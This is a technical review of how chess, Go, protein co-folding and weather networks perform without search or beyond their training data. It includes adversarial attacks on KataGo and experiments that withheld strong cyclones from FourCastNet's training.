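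The label "grandmaster-level" is based on the higher figure, and Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think it overstates the evidence. They point out that almost all the human opponents in this research played blitz on Lichess, where ratings run well above over-the-board ratings. The only other record they found is a 5–0 result against a player rated above 2100, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where a human has hours to think. The ratings also apply only to standard chess. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, the 270M network drops closer to amateur level, according to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025).

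### Better at puzzles, worse at games

A network that imitates a search learns something slightly different from what it needs to play without one. Miłosz and colleagues identify two such mismatches in Leela's training. The network learns to match how often MCTS visited each move, which is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot search. The training games were also played with search, and a network playing without it is weaker and reaches different positions.

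To correct both, they took Leela's released Chessformer network and let it play against itself without any search. After each move, the training method compares the network's estimates of the expected score before and after:

$$A = \bigl(1 - v(s')\bigr) - v(s)$$

Here $v(s)$ is the expected score of the player about to move, with a draw counting as ½, and $s'$ is the position after the move, seen from the opponent's side. If the estimate is 0.50 before the move and 0.40 for the opponent after it, $A$ is +0.10 and training makes the move more likely. A penalty keeps the network from abandoning moves to which its original version gave a substantial probability. When Miłosz and colleagues trained without any such restraint, the network put 99.9% of its probability for the first four half-moves on a single line.

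After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but playing strength barely changed. This version's rating rose by about 12 points, with a margin of error of 8, and the best of eight self-play versions gained about 17. The 17-point gain is partly luck because it is the highest of eight results, and each version comes from a single training run.

As a control, Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions for the same number of steps, after removing the test puzzles from the training set. Its accuracy on the test puzzles rose to 96.8%, by far the largest gain, and on the hardest ones it rose from 60% to 68%. But the network's rating fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against its original version, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

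The researchers attribute the loss to training on a fixed set of positions instead of positions from the network's own games. Puzzle positions are also unusual because each contains a winning tactic. Most positions in a game contain none, and a player that always expects one may damage a sound position by playing for it.

The tournament of Ruoss and colleagues shows the same separation between rating and puzzle accuracy, without special training. Their 270M network and Leela's policy network have nearly equal ratings, but the 270M network fails on 4.6% of puzzles and Leela's fails on 11.4%. The 270M network also solves almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, which is rated 171 points higher.

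Puzzle accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a general understanding of chess. The network that trained on puzzles improved on new puzzles but not at whole games, even though the rules and pieces were the same, so a test of understanding needs to include more than one kind of task. This result doesn't show that the original network's skill was shallow, because the extra training may have damaged abilities it already had.

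The gains from self-play without search were also limited. In 71% of the positions where the original network chose wrongly, the right move was its second choice, and training often made it the first. But in the 390 positions where the original network gave the right move a probability below 5%, neither of the two versions that Miłosz and colleagues examined chose it.

### Exchanging search for training

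The chess comparisons mostly use one fixed amount of search. An older study, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), varied both search and training in Hex, a board game in which players take turns placing stones to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then tested saved versions of the networks on the largest board with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

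With ten times more computation in training, a player could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search during play. At this rate, a player that needs a tree of 225 nodes could need only 15 after ten times the training and a single node after a hundred times. Jones had expected search during play to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Search during play has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it across all the positions that may arise.

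The result supports the idea that training can compress search into weights. But every network learned from a 64-node search, so the additional training computation included more search. Also, 9 × 9 Hex is small enough for the best agents to play about as well as a perfect program, whereas the best chess networks remain far below the engines. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found that strength grows with training computation in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but that finding is separate from the rate at which training can replace search.

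Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied each use of search in MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, separately. MuZero is not given the rules, so it learns a model that predicts rewards, values and promising actions, and runs MCTS inside that model. The eight test environments were Sokoban, 9 × 9 Go, three Pac-Man or Atari-style games and three tasks in controlling a simulated body. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of full MuZero.

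| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Only to compute what the policy network should learn | 68.5% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both purposes during training, and at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. At test time, search made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Even during training, a shallow search that looked two steps ahead gave reasonable results in Sokoban and Go.

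More search sometimes made play worse. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with a search that tried all actions in order, performance fell sharply, even with a perfect simulator. The value network had learned mainly from actions the policy favoured, so its estimates for unlikely actions were poor, and the new search used those estimates without correcting for this. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues should be less vulnerable to this problem because its training data included Stockfish's evaluations of bad moves as well as good ones.

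A 2026 self-play experiment by Miłosz and colleagues fits the same pattern. Their network had already gained most of its skill from search, and self-play without search added little strength. However, the experiment lasted only 2,000 steps, so it provides little evidence of what longer training without search could achieve.

### New levels and new tasks

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether search helps agents more in unfamiliar situations by training them on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man and testing them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped only slightly, and using more than 125 simulations hurt performance because the model's errors accumulated. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but the agents still performed well below the level they could have reached by training on the new mazes.

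This result weakens the claim that networks transfer poorly because they lack search. Search depends on the policy to select candidate actions and on the value network to evaluate the resulting states. If those networks fail in a new setting, accurate simulation cannot fully compensate.

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested MuZero on new levels of Procgen, a set of 16 video games. The new levels had different layouts but the same aims. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, MuZero scored 0.50, and a closely matched agent without a model or planning scored 0.36. When this second agent also had to learn a predictive model, without using it to plan, its score rose to 0.45. So about two thirds of MuZero's advantage came with learning to predict, and the rest with using the predictions to plan. Giving MuZero additional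 prediction tasks raised its score as high as 0.64, a larger gain than planning had brought.

The other benchmark, Meta-World, uses a simulated robot arm and changes the task itself, for example from picking up an object to pushing it. After training on 10 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks and 26.5% of attempts at new ones. With 45 training tasks, the figures were 77.2% and 17.7%. Planning helped on the new tasks, where the agent without it succeeded in 6.8% of attempts after training on 10 tasks and 10.8% after training on 45, but both agents lost most of their skill.

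MuZero may have failed partly because it had to infer the task from only the last 15 frames. With further training on the new tasks, its success rate rose to 94.1% when it had first been trained on 10 tasks and 76.7% when it had first been trained on 45. The 45-task agent without planning did slightly better, at 78.1%. Anand and colleagues describe the transfer as weak but positive, because agents with earlier training learned the new tasks faster than agents trained from scratch.

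### Search that the switch does not reach

Turning off MCTS does not turn off any search that the network has learned to carry out in its own layers. The strength that remains can't show whether there is one, and the network's failures don't settle the matter either. Miłosz and colleagues tested Leela's Chessformer policy network, before any further training, on positions with a forced mate:

| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
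|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

The network has more chances to go wrong in longer mates, because every move has to be right. Dividing each figure by the one before gives a rough estimate for the first move alone, if the positions that follow are about as hard as the shorter puzzles. By this estimate, the network finds the first move of a mate in four about 83% of the time and of a mate in five about 75% of the time.

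The network's accuracy declines gradually as mates get longer, whereas a program that checked every line to a fixed depth would find all mates within that depth and miss most of those beyond it. An unreliable internal search could produce this gradual decline, but so could learned patterns that cover short mates better than long ones.

Changing the number of layers gives an equally ambiguous result. Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with the same number of parameters but different depths. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 79.5% with 8 and 81.3% with 16, then fell back to 79.5% with 32. An internal search might need several layers to follow a line of play, but so might recognising a complicated pattern. Telling the two apart requires experiments on the activations.

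## Changed rules and hostile opponents: how far game-playing skill carries over

Ordinary games and puzzles can't show whether a chess network has learned the rules or only which moves are usual in familiar positions. To distinguish between the two, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025) removed certain kinds of position from the training data and tested the network on them.

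### Legal moves and good moves on unfamiliar boards

They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on ChessBench, using the same design as Ruoss and colleagues. They first removed positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, because a player has more pieces of one kind than at the start, such as three white queens or two bishops of one colour on squares of the same shade. Removing these positions, which made up 0.43% of the data, left about 525 million.

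The network outputs one move from a list of 1,968, and no other program removes the illegal ones, so each answer can be tested for both legality and quality. Rule extrapolation is the ability to choose legal moves on unfamiliar boards, and strategy adaptation is the ability to choose good ones. Mészáros and colleagues judged quality by whether the network solved puzzles and whether Stockfish ranked its moves highly.

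Some unfamiliar boards came from real games and puzzles with promoted pieces. Others were starting positions with shuffled back-rank pieces, including those from Chess960, which otherwise keeps the ordinary rules. The most extreme boards held only the two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same as Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
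|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-shade bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
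| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network's knowledge of the rules carried over well. It made only four illegal moves on the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, all with a pinned piece, which must stay where it is to shield its king. The network must have learned how each piece moves in a way that still works when there is a third queen on the board, because it could not have done this by memorising which moves go with which boards.

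Move quality is harder to judge from the table. Puzzles give the clearest evidence, because nearly every step has only one good move. The network completely solved 58.8% of the familiar puzzles and 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar solutions were slightly shorter on average, so the real drop may be a little larger. In game positions with extra pieces, agreement with Stockfish fell much further, but a player with three queens often has several winning moves, so the network can disagree with Stockfish and still choose a winning move.

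The high top-ten figures for starting positions are less impressive than they look, because there are at most 20 legal first moves and a random one would be in the top ten at least half the time. Stockfish and the network almost never open by moving a pawn one square. Excluding those moves leaves 12, and a random choice among them would be in the top ten about 83% of the time. In 72% of Chess960 starting positions, the network pushed the *c*- or *d*-pawn two squares, while Stockfish did so in only 28%. The network seems to have favored the same opening moves even when the pieces behind the pawns had changed places.

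On the knights-and-rooks boards, the network almost completely failed to adapt its strategy. Nine in ten of its moves were legal, but only 2.0% matched Stockfish's first choice and 13.8% were in Stockfish's top ten. These rates may be close to chance. If such a board has 70 legal moves, for example, a random legal move would match the first choice 1.4% of the time and be in the top ten 14% of the time.

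### Why Chess960 gives two different results

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games. In each tournament it met five weakened versions of Stockfish, set to levels 0 to 4 on a scale of 0 to 20. Separately, it played people and bots on Lichess.

| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place among six programs | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Share of tournament points | 61% | 36% | 15% |
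| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |

In the tournaments, shuffling the pieces lowered the network's Elo rating relative to each of the five engines by between 224 and 253 points. On Lichess, shuffling did not appear to lower its rating. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because human players also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns. Ratings are relative, so they stay the same if everyone gets worse by the same amount. Stockfish searches afresh in every position, so shuffling should weaken it less.

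An earlier test fits this explanation. Ruoss and colleagues entered the 9-million-parameter version of their network on Lichess, where it reached a rating of 2054 in standard chess but only 1539 in Chess960. It played almost entirely against bots, many of which presumably search.

Mészáros and colleagues' network was rated 1550 on Lichess in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. These ratings are weak evidence of how far its skill carries over, because its opponents were so different. In standard chess, their average rating was 1572 and 14% of the games were against humans. In Chess960, the average was 2041 and 57% of the games were against humans. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1571 should score about 6% against opponents rated 2041, yet the network scored 30%. Either the opponents' ratings varied widely or the network's own rating had not settled after 100 games. The two ratings also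 come from different pools of players. The standard rating was better than 48.5% of its pool, while the Chess960 rating was better than only 42.9%.

The tournament comparison is more reliable because the opponents stayed the same. It also rules out the simplest explanation of the drop, that the network chose bad opening moves, because Stockfish at full strength played the first ten moves for both sides in each Chess960 game.

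In the chess variant Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network played legal moves 96.0% of the time but finished last, behind five versions of an engine built for chess variants. It won 31 of its 250 games as White. The paper's text gives 76 wins in 250 games as Black, but the game-by-game results imply 45. The 76 is the total for both colours, which also matches the overall score of 15%.

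Mészáros and colleagues take the network's better result as Black in Horde to show that it learned that capturing pieces is good. However, this is already good advice in ordinary chess. The network's only input is the position, which doesn't indicate that the aim has changed, so it can do well only where the play it learned from ordinary chess also suits the new game. Horde also slightly favours Black, who wins 52% of games on Lichess.

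### What the stronger network encodes without familiar openings

The network of Mészáros and colleagues is a much weaker player than the 270M network of Ruoss and colleagues, so the stronger network might not share its failures. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examined the stronger network on Chess960 positions. Citing Ruoss and colleagues, it puts the network's rating at 2750 and describes a fall towards amateur level in Chess960. However, Ruoss and colleagues report neither the rating nor the fall for this network, and their only Chess960 rating is for the 9M version. How much strength the 270M network loses in Chess960 is therefore unknown.

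The study measured whether the network's activations encode strategic ideas that human players use. Experts annotated 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six ideas, such as control of the centre or a knight outpost (an advanced square where enemy pawns can't easily drive the knight away). The researchers trained probes to recognise each idea from the network's activations on standard positions, then applied them to Chess960. With the most accurate type of probe, accuracy fell from 83.6% in standard chess to 72.4% in Chess960 for knight outposts, and from 77.2% to 72.9% for centre control.

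Across all six ideas and three types of probe, the drop in accuracy ranged from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averaged 7.6. The abstract overstates this drop as 10–20%. Some of the information the probes extract from the activations evidently depends on standard arrangements of pieces, but the better probes retain most of their accuracy above chance.

The probes also became less accurate with depth, often scoring between 70% and 85% in the early layers but only 50% to 65% at layer 15. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers conclude that the network's later representations become alien to human thinking. However, the later layers may simply be preparing the final score for a move, in which case information that has already been used no longer needs to be easy to read.

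The probes may also account for part of the drop in Chess960. A probe trained on standard positions can fail on new ones even if the network handles them well. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did even worse, but they had just 240 positions to learn from. The researchers didn't alter any activations or check the quality of the network's moves in these positions, so their results can't show that weaker encoding of these ideas makes the network play worse.

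### Beating a Go program that searches

None of these chess networks uses a tree search, and adding one might repair their failures. The Go program KataGo provides a test, because it combines an AlphaZero-style network with MCTS and plays far above human level. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid of points, and they capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it.

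Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network on any position but could not see its weights.

The first attack worked only against the network without search. The attacker got the network to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of these games. After the network's last move before passing, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5%, but it actually won 1.2% of the time.

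A little search was enough to stop this attack. KataGo was no longer vulnerable with 32 or more visits (simulated continuations) per move. Search probably helped because the mistake has an immediate consequence. Once both players have passed, the search program can count the score exactly and no longer needs the network's estimate.

Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a hand-written rule against early passing and repeated the training. The new attacker found a different weakness. It builds a small group of stones, gets KataGo to surround the group with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, and loses a large part of the board.

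This attacker won all 1,048 games against the network without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 82% of games with a million visits and 72% with ten million, when a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Those last two percentages come from only 50 games each.

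The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, who don't fall for the ring. It beats KataGo by exploiting one specific error in KataGo's evaluation.

The error is also simple enough for people to exploit. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He used the same plan against KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, with 100,000 visits each. The weakness isn't limited to one set of weights, since the trained attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo, without training against either.

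### How a misjudged group misleads the search

KataGo's search applies the true rules of Go, so it detects the capture if a simulated continuation reaches it. Most continuations stop earlier, and the search then relies on the network's estimate of the position. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, every continuation that stops before the capture returns a good score, and more search adds more estimates with the same error.

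A rough calculation shows why even a huge budget may not help. Suppose that each position has three plausible moves and the search examines them evenly. With 4,096 visits, it can look between seven and eight moves ahead:

$$\frac{\log 4{,}096}{\log 3} \approx 7.6 \qquad\qquad \frac{\log 10{,}000{,}000}{\log 3} \approx 14.7$$

With ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many, the search reaches only seven moves deeper. Both searches miss a fatal mistake made 20 moves before the capture. MCTS doesn't examine moves evenly and can follow a few lines much more deeply, but the same mistaken network helps choose those lines.

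KataGo's forecasts fit this account. In games it lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues found that with more search, KataGo more accurately evaluated the last positions in which it could still have saved a lost game. But when the attacker beat KataGo with ten million visits, the decisive mistake came further ahead of the capture than in games by an earlier version of the attacker. Wang and colleagues think that training led the attacker to favour traps that take more search to detect.

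The error also leaves a trace inside the network. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Training KataGo against the attack changed those channels in a similar way. This suggests where the misjudgement may arise, but they did not alter the channels to test whether KataGo would then defend itself.

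### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits per move, by forming a slightly different ring.

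Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They trained new attackers against each defended program, so the win rates below show how well each defence held against attackers trained to get around it. The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues.

| Program under attack | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
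| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training games that start from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same, with longer training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Same, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine further rounds of training | Attacker and defender trained in turn | 65,536 | 42% |
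| New Go program | Vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

When KataGo and its attackers were trained in turns, KataGo learned to beat each attacker it met, usually quickly and in more than 95% of games. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. But each new attacker found another form of the ring, with a different size, position or group of stones inside. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle. Even after many examples, KataGo still lacked a general way to judge rings, and what it learned from one did not carry over reliably to the next.

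The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained one attacker with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended network. It won 81% of games when KataGo had 512 visits, but only 4% when KataGo had 4,096. Search can therefore make a partly repaired network much safer against some attackers, although the more heavily trained attacker in the table still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

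KataGo also had a weakness unrelated to rings. One attacker induces it to give away two stones in a position where it needs to recapture one immediately, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with 512 visits, though it did worse against deeper search. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids, but this did not ensure that the network took the rule into account when judging the position.

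Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch by self-play to test one explanation for the ring weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had proposed that such a network learns a local method for deciding whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. A transformer isn't limited to combining information locally. The trained transformer reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits but remained vulnerable. Even without having played it before, the original attacker won 2.5% of games when the transformer had 512 visits.

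The weakness therefore does not require convolution, although a much deeper transformer might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that trains against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to build the trap or to avoid it. They did not test this directly. They mention a hybrid of the two network types, developed by another group at the same time, that resisted ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

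As of mid-2024, none of the three defences had stopped newly trained attackers. Tseng and colleagues still think a full defence may be possible, because it takes little training to stop any one fixed attack. Most of the computation goes into finding the attacks. In the defence that trained attackers and defender in turn, the attackers took 18 times as much computation as the defender.

### Rules, strategy and reliability

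The network of Mészáros and colleagues can identify legal moves on boards where it is poor at identifying good ones. One of the networks trained by Ruoss and colleagues shows the opposite pattern, playing well without reliably separating legal moves from illegal ones. They tested how often their networks ranked a legal move first when illegal moves were also available. A version trained to name the best move did so at least 99.5% of the time. A version trained to score moves, the method behind their strongest player, did so in 10.5% of puzzles and almost never in ordinary positions. Stockfish had scored only legal moves, so this version was never trained to give illegal ones a low score. During games, ordinary code supplies the list of legal moves.

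KataGo has exact rules, superhuman strategy and a search that uses both, but it falls into a trap that amateurs avoid. Reliability against a hostile opponent is therefore a separate ability, and it needs a different kind of test. Go players had trained with KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. The chess studies used fixed sets of positions and opponents that had not trained to beat the network. A score of 97% legal moves on such a set estimates how the network usually behaves, but an opponent that deliberately looked for positions where it plays illegal moves could make those moves far more common.

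## Protein and weather models outside their training data

KataGo's search could use the exact rules of Go. Networks that predict molecular structures or the weather usually have no such rules, so they have to learn any physics they use from their training examples. To test how much physics these networks learned, researchers have altered molecules so that they should no longer fit together, and have withheld the strongest storms from a weather model's training data.

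### Direct answers, refined or repeated

A co-folding model predicts how a protein and other molecules fit together. It takes the protein's sequence of amino acids, called residues, and the chemical structure of a ligand, a smaller molecule that may bind to the protein. Most models also take the aligned sequences of related proteins, and known structures of close relatives as templates. The model outputs a position for every atom, with a confidence score. The best-known model is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, and others include RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

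The weather model FourCastNet takes the state of the atmosphere, described by 20 variables on a global grid, and predicts the state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast, so a five-day forecast takes 20 passes.

Protein and weather models do not compare plans as a game program does, but "no search" only partly fits co-folding models. These models use diffusion to refine random atom positions over many passes. A user can also generate several structures and keep the one with the highest confidence score, which amounts to a small search with a learned evaluation.

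Newer weather models use sampling without this selection. They produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ because of random inputs, and its spread shows how uncertain the outlook is. These models vary widely in how much computation they use. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that GenCast, a diffusion model, runs its network 39 times for each 12-hour step, or 1,170 times for a 15-day forecast. FGN covers six hours per pass, so it needs only 60 passes for the same forecast.

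### Changing the pocket around a ligand

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested the four co-folding models on CDK2, an enzyme that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. Positively charged residues in the enzyme's pocket hold ATP's negatively charged phosphate groups in place. The researchers replaced all 11 residues whose side chains lie within 3.5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of ATP.

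They also ran physical simulations that calculate the forces between atoms and estimate how often the ligand stays bound:

| Replacement for the 11 residues | Intended effect | Bound in simulation | Where the models placed ATP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 61% | In the pocket |
| Glycine | Removes the side chains that hold ATP | 42% | In the pocket, in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine | Fills the pocket with bulky, water-repelling groups | 0% | Shifted in some predictions, entirely inside the pocket in two |
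| Dissimilar residues | Reverses size and polarity | 0% | In the pocket, with little change in position |

The glycine test is weak evidence against the models, because ATP also stayed bound much of the time in the simulation. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone, and nothing blocks it from entering. The other two changes are stronger evidence, and several predictions for them had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

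CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1 with an inhibitor, a complex that none of the models had trained on. Three of the four models placed the inhibitor almost correctly in the unaltered protein and still placed it there after each of the three changes. The models can't have memorised this complex, but they could have learned where such enzymes usually have their pocket, because MEK1 belongs to the same broad family as CDK2.

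A larger test applied the three changes to 285 complexes, using only AlphaFold 3. A placement counted as unaltered if the ligand's atoms stayed within an average of 2 ångströms of their measured positions. More than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had placed correctly stayed in place after a change. Among predictions with a confidence above 80 out of 100, 42% to 52% had the original placement after a change, compared with 78% without one. The model moved the ligand in many cases, but it often gave high confidence to a placement that the altered pocket no longer supported.

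Changes to the ligand also produced mixed results. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which blocks the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its enzyme. In simulation, the share of time the sugar stayed bound fell from 91% to 81% after one methyl group and to 6% after two. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the sugar out of its pocket as methyl groups were added. Boltz-1 placed it close to the original site after every addition. Chai-1 expelled it after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response, though in their simulation the sugar was still bound most of the time at that point.

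When ATP's negative phosphates were replaced with positively charged groups, the molecule never took up its original position in simulation. All four models still placed it there when it had one positive group. When it had three, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the pocket, while the other two models barely moved it.

These results don't fit pure memorisation. In the CDK2 pocket with dissimilar residues, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 stacked one of ATP's rings against a newly introduced tryptophan, a favourable contact that was not possible in the original pocket. Masters and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's sensitivity to the changes and the number of relevant training examples. The models seem to have learned some local chemistry, but the overall pattern of the protein can override it.

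The researchers offer a plausible explanation. Changing a few residues probably doesn't affect which related sequences and templates the search finds, so much of the network's input stays the same. The training structures also mostly show ligands where they bind, so a network can learn little from them about what makes binding fail. Testing without the related sequences and templates would help show whether the network has learned little physics or has learned it but gives it too little weight.

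### New molecules in old and new pockets

Altered pockets are artificial, but structures published after a model's training can show how it handles real novelty. Walters explains in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* that the benchmark Runs N' Poses measures success against similarity to the training set, comparing the protein's sequence, the binding site and the ligand. IPT's trade article *Co-Folding Models* reports that across 2,600 such complexes, accuracy fell almost linearly as similarity decreased, to about 20% for the most novel ligand positions.

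*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports a more favourable result from a test on 557 previously unreported ligands of Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Co-folding models predicted the ligands' positions better than DOCK3.7, a conventional program that tries many positions and scores them. Every ligand bound in the same pocket, so the models had to handle new ligands but didn't have to find a new kind of binding site.

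### Hiding the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) directly controlled a weather model's training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The team trained FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

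A storm is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics roughly marks a storm of Category 3 or above, and Sun and colleagues counted storms below 970 hPa as Category 5. They made five training sets and trained five networks on each:

| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
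| A random quarter of the data, with all strong storms kept | Similar |
| All samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Such samples in the western Pacific only | All western Pacific test storms intensified, many to below 970 hPa |
| Such samples in the North Atlantic only | All North Atlantic test storms intensified, many to below 970 hPa |

The second row rules out too little data as the explanation for the third version's failure. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from networks trained on strong storms reached Category 5. Every forecast from the third version's networks, which were trained without strong storms, showed Lee weakening at first and then strengthening slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa. Even when a forecast began with a storm stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, these networks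 predicted that it would weaken towards the range they were trained on.

The weather models' training data still contained cyclones outside the tropics with pressure as low as that of the tropical cyclones, but these examples did not help because they came from a different process. Cyclones outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water vapour, and the two kinds relate wind to pressure differently.

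Training on strong storms in another ocean helped, even though the input implicitly reveals where a storm is. The western Pacific was the harder test because networks trained without its strong storms had far fewer examples to learn from. That ocean accounted for about 51% of the strong-storm samples, compared with 9% for the North Atlantic. These networks still matched the fully trained ones on 3 of 13 storms there.

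Ordinary scores would not have revealed the failure, because the networks trained without strong storms predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms about as accurately as the others.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed gradient-wind balance, a relation between wind and pressure in a rotating storm:

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

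The left side is the inward push from the pressure field, which depends on gravity $g$ and on how steeply the height $Z$ of a constant-pressure surface rises with distance $r$ from the centre. The right side adds the centrifugal effect of wind speed $V$ to the effect of the Earth's rotation, $f$. The ERA5 storms followed this relation closely, but FourCastNet's storms did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. The network could therefore forecast Category 5 storms well without reproducing this relation. Since both versions departed from it, that departure can't explain why only one failed.

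The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because they had enough compute to train it 25 times, and they expect newer models with similar training to share the limitation.

### Later evidence on storms and records

A later experiment with withheld storms had a different result. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained StormGen, a diffusion model, on rainfall in southeast Texas, leaving out 96 extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the first hours of a withheld storm, the model generated 32 continuations. For a typical storm, 34.4% of these came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity.

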